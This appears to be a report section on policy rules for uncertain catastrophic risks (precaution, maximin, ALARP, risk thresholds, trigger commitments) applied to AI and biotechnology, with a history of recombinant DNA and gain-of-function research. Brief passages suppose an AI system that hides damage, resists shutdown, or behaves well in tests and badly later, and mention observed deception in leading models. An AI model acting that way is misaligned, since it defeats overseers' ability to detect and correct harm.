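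### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers have mostly used a looser rule than any of these, the precautionary principle, under which governments may, or must, act against a danger before anyone has proved it. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, distinguishes weak versions from strong ones. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, by a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, is stronger. It covers any threat to health or the environment and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity that poses the threat.

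The legal scholar Richard Stewart divided the principle into four versions, which would lead to very different rules for a laboratory that wants to alter a flu virus:

- The government may regulate the work even though nobody has proved that the altered virus could spread.
- The government must set limits with a margin of safety, for example by allowing only changes that fall well short of any known to make a virus more contagious.
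- The laboratory must use the best available containment unless it can show that the work poses no appreciable risk.
- The laboratory may not do the work at all unless it can show this.

Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle, which he considers obvious. People buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn down. He objects to the strong versions because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. A ban on a genetically modified crop might protect people from an unknown danger, but it might also deprive poor people of cheap food. If the government must prove that its ban is safe, just as the company must prove that its crop is safe, the strong principle forbids the crop, the ban and everything in between, so it gives no guidance.

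People may overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. Sunstein suggests that they dislike losses more than they like equal gains, assume that nature is mostly harmless, and pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind. Governments are selective too. Sunstein cites research showing that Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

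Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden of proof is useful because it makes companies research the dangers of their own products. This is a good reason to make AI developers test their models, since they know them better than anyone else. A law can also avoid the paralysis Sunstein describes by requiring proof of safety only from people who want to do something new. But such a law assumes that existing conditions are safe enough, which is doubtful if the new technology might prevent the next pandemic.

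### The risk of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, try to avoid paralysis by applying the strong principle only to global ruin, meaning a loss from which humanity or the natural world could never recover. Their model is a gambler who loses everything and can't bet again.

Suppose that each new product of some kind has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin. Any single product might look acceptable, but after 10,000 products there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has caused ruin, and after 50,000 the chance is over 99 percent. Taleb and colleagues add that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is effectively infinite and no benefit can make up for it.

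"The Precautionary Principle" accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harms that stay local. It allows this analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because a meltdown would not spread around the world and engineers have studied the dangers extensively. It does not allow it for genetically modified crops, because they can breed with wild plants and nobody could then separate the two. By 2014 almost 90 percent of American corn was genetically modified, so a hidden fault in the food could affect nearly everyone at once. Traditional breeders also change genes, but gradually and in many separate places, so a harmful variety tends to die out before it spreads. Putting a fish gene into a tomato skips this gradual process.

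Taleb and colleagues reject the good record of genetically modified crops as a defense, because evidence of ruin would come too late. They also say that people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious, since greater uncertainty makes the worst outcomes more likely. Cowen started from much the same uncertainty but recommended going ahead.

The available evidence on genetically engineered crops is reassuring. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, found no sign that foods from these crops were less safe than other foods. Health trends looked similar in North America, where people had eaten such foods since the 1990s, and Western Europe, where people ate far less of them. The report did find that insects and weeds had become resistant in many places, which is a serious problem for farmers but falls far short of ruin.

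That record doesn't fully answer an argument about rare disasters. How the crops could spread is more relevant. Corn can't survive for long in the wild, because its seeds stay attached to the cob unless someone removes them. Genetically modified canola can, and ecologists have found it growing along roads in North Dakota, so new genes can escape from fields. But a gene that protects a weed from one herbicide gives it little advantage where nobody sprays that herbicide. Breeders have also used radiation and chemicals since the early twentieth century to cause random mutations, and farmers have grown thousands of the resulting varieties. Those varieties didn't go through the long trial either, so it is hard to see why only genetic engineering should count as a risk of ruin.

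The mathematical argument that repeated risks make ruin certain also depends on the risk staying the same each time, but people may learn to make later products safer. If the first product has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total never exceeds 1 in 5,000. As with virus research, treating ruin as infinitely bad gives no answer if refusing the technology might also lead to ruin. For example, engineered crops might one day save people from a plant disease that destroys the world's staple foods.

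The distinction between local and global harm is still useful for comparing the three technologies. Mirror bacteria fit the description of ruin much better than corn does. Drone attacks could be terrible, but their harm would mostly stay local. A runaway AI system would count as ruin if people could never regain control of it.

### When maximin makes sense

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein wrote that eliminating the worst case is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but he listed four conditions that make it attractive. Two are that the worst case is fairly likely, or that it is so bad that it matters even if it is very unlikely. In both cases, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also recommend eliminating it. The other two conditions are a heavy tail and a complete lack of probabilities.

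His 2024 article examines the lack of probabilities more closely. It builds on the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin was reasonable if people can't estimate the probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options. Stephen Gardiner, an environmental philosopher, based a narrow precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the chances, an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

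Economists have objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin, because the rule can require accepting a very probable bad outcome to avoid a one in a million chance of something slightly worse. Sunstein answers that this objection relies on probabilities, while the rule is for cases in which nobody has them. He concedes that such cases are rare and that regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities. He also considers the rule trivial when the precaution costs almost nothing, since everyone would take it anyway.

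Choosing is hard when a precaution requires large sacrifices. Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what people would lose by preventing it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. Sunstein thinks eliminating the worst cases from AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Rawls's second condition therefore fails for AI as a whole.

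The conditions for maximin can hold for particular uses of a technology. Letting an AI system launch nuclear missiles without human approval might save a few minutes, but the worst outcome is nuclear war. Building a mirror cell also seems to meet the conditions, if scientists can get most of the medical benefits by making mirror-image molecules chemically. Maximin is easier to defend for specific decisions like these than for AI or biotechnology in general.

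Even there, judgments about what is realistic can change. Sunstein notes that scholars once used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples of when to apply maximin, and that both now look badly out of date.

### Testing options in many futures

The rules so far have used two possible futures, but officials usually face many more. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a method for dealing with them, now called robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions in which it would fail, rather than starting with a prediction of the future.

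The first step is to list the options, the facts that nobody knows and the results that would count as failure. Suppose an official is considering a staged release of an AI system. The unknown facts are how long it would take to notice that the system was doing damage, from 1 to 10 months, and how much damage it would do each month, from 1 to 10 units. The official counts any total above 40 units as a failure. (These figures are invented.)

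Next, a computer calculates how the plan would do in each future. Ten possible delays and ten levels of monthly damage make 100 futures. If the total damage is the delay multiplied by the monthly damage, the staged release fails in 28 of them. Nobody has claimed that the 100 futures are equally likely, so this doesn't mean the release has a 28 percent chance of failing.

The analysts then look for what the failures have in common. In this example, every failure involves a delay of at least 5 months and monthly damage of at least 5 units. The plan fails in 28 of the 36 futures that meet both conditions. The official can now ask whether damage that serious could go unnoticed for that long, which is a much more specific question than whether AI is dangerous.

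If nobody can rule it out, the official revises the plan and tests it again. Halving the delay through better monitoring would reduce failures from 28 to 4. Restricting the first stage to halve monthly damage as well would prevent the last four, but fewer people would benefit from the system. The official can compare the drawbacks of each change with the failures it prevents, and keep revising until further protection no longer seems worth the drawbacks.

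Water planners have used this method. In the 2000s RAND worked with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, and tested the agency's long-term plan against hundreds of futures. The plan became very expensive mainly when the climate turned drier, deliveries from elsewhere fell and less rain soaked into the groundwater. The planners could then look for measures that helped in those conditions, such as conserving and recycling more water, without agreeing on how likely those conditions were.

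Water planners had good models of rivers, reservoirs and demand, but nobody has a comparable model of how people might lose control of AI. In the invented example, the analysts assumed that damage stops once somebody notices it. If the system could hide or resist a shutdown, all 100 calculations would be wrong in the same way. A plan can also look robust only because the analysts left out the futures in which it would fail. The method is therefore more useful for finding a plan's weaknesses than for proving that the plan is safe.

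### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend AI policies that are robust in a similar sense, meaning that the policies would remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it, while other researchers expect a superintelligence that might escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think evidence will soon settle this dispute, and, as in their earlier essay, they consider the probability estimates too unreliable to decide it.

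They also doubt that a compromise would work, because protecting against one kind of AI can make the other more dangerous. If only a few closely watched companies may build powerful AI, governments might find it easier to contain a superintelligence. But those companies would gain great power, and one flaw in a widely used model could affect everyone who depends on it, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Making AI widely available would avoid this concentration but make a superintelligence harder to contain.

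Their answer is resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. They divide the measures into four groups:

- strengthening democracy in general, including a free press and fair labor markets;
- building knowledge and capacity, for example by funding research on risks and hiring technical experts in government;
- direct defenses, such as early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers;
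- spreading AI and its regulation more widely, for example through openly released models and several competing regulators.

The first three groups should help whichever side is right about AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that AI is merely a new tool but says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons, which is the kind of agreement the two hope for. They admit that the fourth group might make a superintelligence harder to control, so it is not robust by their own test, yet they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would be harder than ending a government funding program, because nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

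Resilience also helps less if a catastrophe allows no recovery. It can help a hospital reopen after a cyberattack, but it can't reverse extinction. The ruin argument is much stronger for such catastrophes than for corn. In the original payoff table, a staged release does better than proceeding in the dangerous case because people notice the harm and stop. If they noticed too late, the staged release would yield −300, the same as proceeding. It would then have no advantage, since proceeding gains more if the technology is benign. An official using expected value would proceed if the probability of danger was below 25 percent and halt if it was above.

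Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer. Their idea of resilience includes preventing a shock from turning into harm, and some of those measures could stop an irreversible catastrophe before it starts. For example, screening DNA orders might stop an attacker from obtaining a virus. They also expect a faulty AI system to fail in unimportant jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. Companies usually adopt new machines gradually in this way, but that might not work for a system that behaves well in tests and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. If they are wrong, gradual adoption offers much less protection.

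Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, arguing that restrictions on AI can't keep dangerous abilities scarce for long because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. Like Joy, they contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials such as enriched uranium. They would rather strengthen the defenses of hospitals, schools and power grids, and track dangerous biological materials. They accept that giving defenders a few months with a new model before its release could help, so some restrictions can work alongside these measures.

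They also explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. A president can restrict a few companies by order, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and businesses, which the US government often handles badly. This weakens their own case for resilience, because a plan that works only if Congress, regulators, hospitals and DNA companies all do their part also depends on an uncertain assumption. An official who wants a robust policy should test how well it would work if half of these groups failed to do their part.

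## Setting the size and timing of a response

Rules such as minimax regret help an official choose among existing options. The official also has to decide how strict a precaution should be and when it should start. European and British regulators have written tests for this and use them even when nobody can estimate the risk well.

### The European tests

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains when European authorities may act on incomplete science and how far they may go. They must first identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as fully as they can. If the risk is still too uncertain to determine, the authorities may act, and the lack of a probability estimate does not justify inaction. They should consider a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible. Any measure they choose must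 then pass five tests.

| Test | What the authorities must show | Does it need a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The measure gives the chosen level of protection without aiming at zero risk, and they have considered less restrictive ways to get the same protection | Only to judge whether the protection is enough |
| Non-discrimination | Comparable situations get the same treatment | No |
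| Consistency | The measure resembles those in similar fields where the science is complete | No, but somebody must judge which fields are similar |
| Costs and benefits | Acting is better overall than not acting, in the short and long term | Yes, at least a rough one |
| Review | Research continues, and the measure changes as the science does | No |

Suppose a government wants to ban experiments that could make a flu virus more contagious. If stricter containment would protect people equally well, the ban is disproportionate, whatever the chance of a pandemic. The ban can be proportionate if no milder measure would protect people enough.

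But "enough" means the level of protection the government has chosen, and the Commission calls that choice political. A government that chose a very high level could justify almost any restriction. The consistency test would limit this if similar fields were easy to find. For an AI agent that can copy itself, however, an official could pick computer worms, dangerous microbes or nuclear plants as the similar field and arrive at very different rules, so applying the test still requires comparing unlike dangers.

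The Commission also lets authorities decide who must produce the evidence. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Under the principle, authorities can instead require a producer to prove that a product is not dangerous, but only case by case.

### As low as reasonably practicable

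The British rule that chemical sites must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, also applies to many other employers. The main precedent is *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

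HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. HSE has no formula for cases in between, but its nuclear inspectors have rules of thumb that allow costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones. Being short of money doesn't exempt a company from the duty.

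In most cases inspectors compare a company's precautions with good practice that HSE has already accepted, such as a guard on a machine, rather than estimating the risk. A new technology may have no accepted practice of its own. The company then has to follow whatever good practice does apply and weigh the remaining risk against the cost of reducing it further, which requires at least a rough estimate of that risk.

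When even that is missing, HSE may build a credible scenario and assume that the harm will occur. For example, it can regulate a suspected carcinogen as if the chemical did cause cancer. It does this only if there is good reason to expect serious harm, such as a sound theory or a resemblance to a known hazard. Mirror bacteria would probably qualify. Because the method treats the danger as real without estimating its probability, it can lead to large spending on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong.

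*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, recommends ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) for existential risks, which expected loss can't handle. The harm from an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so even a negligible chance of one would make the expected loss infinite. But ALARP has the same problem, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm. The rule helps only if the assessors put a limit on the harm or rely on good practice, which AI developers are still working out.

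### The break-even probability

Officials who can't agree on a probability can calculate how high it would have to be for a precaution to pay. Suppose a precaution costs c a year and removes a fraction r of the yearly chance of a loss L. If the chance is p, the precaution prevents an average loss of p × r × L a year. It is worth taking when

p > c / (rL)

If a precaution costs $10 billion a year and removes 10 percent of the chance of a $10 trillion loss, the break-even probability is 1 percent a year. An adviser who puts the chance at 2 percent and one who puts it at 20 percent would both support the precaution. For a $100 trillion loss, the break-even probability is 0.1 percent. Under the British rule, if costs may be ten times the benefits, the precaution against the $10 trillion loss would also pass at 0.1 percent.

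Comparing estimates with a break-even probability can settle some real disagreements. The XPT experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people by 2100 at 12 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 2.13 percent. Spread evenly over the years, those are about 0.16 percent and 0.03 percent a year. At $10 million per life, 800 million deaths are a loss of $8,000 trillion, and the break-even probability for the same precaution is 0.00125 percent. Both groups' annual estimates are far above that, so the precaution is worth taking on either one.

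That result assumes $10 billion a year removes 10 percent of the danger. If it removes only 0.1 percent, the break-even probability is 0.125 percent. The experts' figure exceeds that, but the superforecasters' does not, so the two groups could agree about how well the precaution works and still disagree about whether to buy it. Jones's spending estimates also depend heavily on how much danger the spending is assumed to remove.

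Averaging over the uncertainty about r can also mislead. For example, there might be two equally likely futures. In one, AI systems are fairly weak, the yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss is 0.5 percent, and a safeguard removes 20 percent of it. In the other, they are much more capable, the chance is 3.5 percent, and the safeguard does nothing. The average chance is 2 percent and the average effect is 10 percent, so the safeguard seems to prevent an average loss of $20 billion a year. The true average is $5 billion, which is less than the $10 billion cost, because the safeguard has no effect in the future with the higher risk.

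HSE asks companies to vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion changes, particularly when they use the calculation to argue against a precaution. Researchers can also measure parts of r. Wittmann and colleagues, for example, measured how many redesigned proteins the DNA-screening software caught. But r also depends on what share of attackers would order DNA from a company that screens, which nobody knows.

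### Acting now or waiting

The break-even calculation compares acting with not acting, but an official can also wait and decide later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to preserve or develop a natural area. Planners who preserve the area can still develop it later, but they can't restore it once it has been developed. Arrow and Fisher showed that planners who expect to learn more should therefore require more than a positive expected benefit before developing it. The same year, the French economist Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

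The same reasoning applies to releasing a technology. Suppose again that a full release yields 100 if the technology is benign and −300 if it is dangerous, with a 20 percent chance of danger. Waiting a year reduces the gain from a benign technology to 90.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 12 |
| Wait, learn for certain whether it is dangerous, and release only if it is benign | 72 |

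An immediate release looks worthwhile, but waiting is much better if people learn something during the year. Arrow and Fisher called the value of being able to use later knowledge "quasi-option value". In this example it is 60 (72 − 12). The knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. With a test that never raised a false alarm, waiting would be better if the test caught more than about 13 percent of dangerous technologies.

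A delay during which nobody studies the danger has no such value. The European Commission therefore treats precautionary measures as provisional and wants research to continue while they last. The measures end when the science is good enough, not on a fixed date. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, countries that restrict trade on incomplete evidence must look for better evidence. The Commission adds that countries shouldn't be able to use tight budgets to excuse long delays.

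Governments that wait for evidence before regulating can also lose options permanently, just as companies can by releasing too early. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a scientist has published a method for making a virus, a later ban can't take them back. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to control while it is new, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that control is difficult and expensive.

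Competitors also reduce the value of waiting. In the example, suppose a rival has an 80 percent chance of releasing the technology during the year and causing the same harm if it is dangerous. Even with a perfect test, waiting is then worth only 24, barely more than releasing at once. Cowen's point about China would then be strong, although an agreement with the rival would restore most of the value of waiting.

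Precautions can be hard to reverse as well. Pindyck has pointed out that money spent on pollution controls is usually gone for good, which is a reason to wait before spending it. Researchers who leave a field during a long pause may not come back. Irreversibility therefore favors steps that people can easily undo, such as a small trial or a temporary limit on who may use a technology, and these aren't always the stricter option.

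### Commitments with a trigger

An official can also commit now to act later if a specified event occurs. For example, developers might agree that if a model doubles beginners' success at making a virus, they will not release it without certain safeguards. People who think models will never do this give up little by agreeing, and people who expect it soon are promised protection. Setting the condition in advance also makes it harder for a company to explain away an unwelcome result. Several AI developers use capability thresholds this way.

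The commitment fails if the test misses the danger. Hong and colleagues' trial would not have activated a trigger set at twice the success rate, but it was too small to rule out a true effect above that level. Many commitments don't specify a number. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons is the right thing to worry about but too vague to enforce consistently. Testers can also underestimate a model because they don't know how to get its best performance.

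Harm can also come before the safeguards. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and needs four months to install new protections. If a model gains a dangerous ability just after a test, the protections arrive ten months later. If attackers can use the ability within eight months, the protections are two months too late. The company could test more often, prepare the protections in advance, or set the trigger at a weaker ability that usually appears earlier. This earlier trigger will go off more often when there is no danger, and the company may then be tempted to ignore it.

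Waiting for actual harm is reasonable when the harm starts small. A government could suspend a type of drone after its first attack on the wrong target. But it couldn't sensibly wait for the first death from a mirror-bacteria infection, because by then the bacteria might already be spreading outdoors.

### Numerical limits on risk

Some researchers want to limit the risk itself, not only the abilities that might cause it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The paper proposes using training compute only as a first filter, because it is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A model's abilities are a better guide, though the danger also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society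 can defend itself.

The examples come from industries with long safety records. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Under US aviation rules, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. One airplane would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours, so engineers can't confirm that probability by observing flights. They calculate it from the failure rates of parts, which nobody can do for a neural network.

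For this reason, Koessler and colleagues don't recommend basing a decision to release a model on a risk estimate alone. They propose that regulators or companies first set a limit on acceptable risk, then trace how a model could lead to harm, and then work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit without further safeguards. Those abilities become the capability thresholds. Exceeding the risk limit itself might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

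A limit in expected deaths is attractive mainly because it could apply equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds might allow far more risk from one than from the other. A government could in principle extend the limit to virus laboratories and drone fleets, and so have a common scale in the legal sense. Companies would also have to say what risk they consider acceptable before they see their own results, and could choose the cheapest safeguards that meet the limit.

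However, companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates. In virus research, Lipsitch and Galvani's estimate of the pandemic risk was millions of times higher than Fouchier's, so under almost any limit, whether similar work was legal would depend on whose estimate the regulator accepted. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate each step toward the harm. This makes the total harder to manipulate, but everyone involved could still be badly wrong.

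The level is also hard to choose. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years, depending on the industry and country. The total risk allowed also depends on what each limit covers. American rocket regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million. An AI regulator who added categories without lowering the limit for each would increase the total. A limit on harm within 12 months would not cover a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

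Another problem is the baseline for measuring risk. Many developers consider only marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to existing danger, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they use different baselines. Suppose ten companies release equally dangerous models. If each counts the other nine as existing danger, each can report that its model adds almost nothing, even though the ten together have made the world much less safe.

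Existing company policies can lack numerical limits on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0 percent for quantifying the risk it would tolerate, because its policy referred to "severe public safety risks" without any probability. Leaving out a number that nobody can estimate well may be more honest than inventing one, but without one the developer can't show that its capability thresholds keep the risk acceptable.

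Even in Britain, numerical limits affect safety less than they seem to. The Health and Safety Executive's upper limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, and it says such limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the actual rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000. Inspectors had made most workplaces safer by enforcing good practice. AI regulators could do the same without first agreeing on a probability of extinction.

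### Prevention, response and resilience

A catastrophe causes extinction only if people fail to prevent it, fail to contain it and then fail to survive it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), write the probability of extinction as

p = c × g × e

The chance of extinction is c × g × e, where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. If these are 10, 20 and 5 percent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent. Halving any of the three halves the total, so money should go wherever it can halve a probability most cheaply, which may not be where the probability is highest. The first measures to reduce each probability tend to be the cheapest, so a large budget should be divided among all three, while a small one may do more good if spent on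 just one.

The best division depends on the danger. If cases in an outbreak double every week, waiting ten weeks to respond multiplies them by about a thousand, so early detection is especially valuable. Isolated communities with their own food might survive a pandemic but would be less safe from an AI system that was looking for survivors, which is a reason to spend more on preventing an AI catastrophe. Drones alone are unlikely to kill everyone, so the formula is of little use for them, though preventing and stopping attacks still saves lives.

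The three defenses can fail together. A war might lead to the release of a pathogen and also close the laboratories that would have made a vaccine. One defense can also hinder another, as when travel restrictions during a pandemic slow research on a treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues limit their formula to extinction, so it leaves out a permanent loss of control that people survive. It also doesn't show how to divide money between AI and pathogens.

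### When precautions do harm

A precaution may cost much more than the money spent on it. In the earlier example with a $10 trillion loss, suppose the precaution also delays medicines worth $40 billion a year. Its full cost is then $50 billion, and the break-even probability rises from 1 percent to 5 percent. Banning an experiment may increase the danger if the work moves to a less careful laboratory. If it does, the ban isn't justified, however probable the catastrophe is.

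HSE has rules for precautions that transfer risk from one group to another. A fan that removes fumes from a factory may blow them toward the neighbors, and inspectors subtract that harm from the benefit. Sometimes a precaution creates a different danger. Builders can put up barriers to catch objects falling from a scaffold, but the workers who install them might fall. The employer must reduce that risk too, and if it is still greater than the risk to passers-by, the employer should not put up the barriers.

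Regulators may overreact to a shocking event because people want quick action. HSE warns of "heavy penalties" for regulating in response to fears that soon pass. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licenses for companies that run certain outdoor activities, although few people had died in such activities before. HSE attributes this decision to the high standard of care the public expects from such companies, but someone who counts only deaths could reasonably call the licenses disproportionate.

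Germany's decision to close nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident had larger consequences. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They found that the costs of the closures far exceeded even the highest estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and waste disposal. They could make this comparison because power companies record how much electricity each plant produces and scientists know roughly how many people air pollution kills. Deaths that occur because nobody developed a particular drug are much harder to count.

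## Genetic engineering: pauses, containment and research left undone

Since the 1970s, biologists have had to make at least three major decisions about dangers that nobody could estimate well. They dealt with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, mainly by containing it in laboratories. The US government first paused and later banned its own funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Many scientists want nobody to build mirror bacteria at all.

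### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. Other scientists asked whether the altered bacteria might spread and give people cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a simple way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do similar work. Nobody had data on how dangerous this work was. Most of the researchers doing it were biochemists, who had less experience with biological hazards than microbiologists, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*.

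In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking for a voluntary moratorium. The moratorium covered two kinds of experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Boyer and Cohen signed the letter, although it restricted the use of their own method. Laboratories appear to have complied until scientists met seven months later to discuss the risks.

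In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, attended that meeting at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume if scientists planned containment for every experiment and matched it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They described four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks. They also wanted scientists to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying genes from very dangerous microbes, would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines for the institutions it funded.

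This system required scientists only to rank experiments by how worrying they seemed, not to agree on a probability. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that they expected their first estimates to be intuitive and later ones to improve. For example, the 1976 guidelines were generally stricter about DNA from monkeys than about DNA from cold-blooded animals, because a virus hidden in a close relative's DNA seemed more likely to infect people. Scientists could rank the experiments because they were similar to one another, but the ranking would not have helped anyone compare them with nuclear weapons.

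Scientists also needed to test their estimates. Philippe Kourilsky, an Asilomar participant quoted in *Trust in Science*, asked how anyone could determine the reality without experimenting and taking at least a small risk. Containment made such experiments possible. NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into *E. coli* in a high-security laboratory and exposed mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other researchers found that the standard laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions.

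In the meantime, the caution hindered some research, as Stephen Hall describes in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), his history of the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to copy the natural human gene, which required the strictest containment. In 1978 they had to take their work to a British military laboratory, where contamination ruined the experiment. A rival group working with the company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and succeeded that year. Patients could buy the insulin from 1982, so the rules slowed one team but didn't keep the drug from anyone for long. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later said he regretted the moratorium, but by then researchers had tested the danger, and nobody had those results in 1974.

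Critics objected to how few people made the decision. *A Controversy On Tape* describes a discussion that began within a small circle of scientists, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel allowed the work with some extra safeguards. Its members had no training in the field but reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, which suggests that Asilomar could have included the public and still reached its main result.

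The organizers also left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret weapons program that would use genetic engineering, and laboratory containment offers no protection against a government that intends to release what it makes. *CRISPR as agent* criticizes a related assumption in the meeting's summary, that scientists who build new organisms can also build barriers to control them. That assumption turned out to be reasonable for accidents with weakened bacteria.

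### Making pathogens more dangerous

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That year, Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use to study how flu might behave in people. Supporters hoped to learn which changes to watch for in wild viruses and to prepare vaccines earlier. Critics feared that a worker might carry the virus out of the laboratory or that someone might copy the method.

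In 2014, US government laboratories had several accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. That October, the government paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS (minutes of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, or NSABB, 2016). *The New York Times* later reported that the pause initially stopped 21 projects and that NIH made exceptions for ten. Some of the exceptions were for work on MERS in mice, which scientists needed to test treatments.

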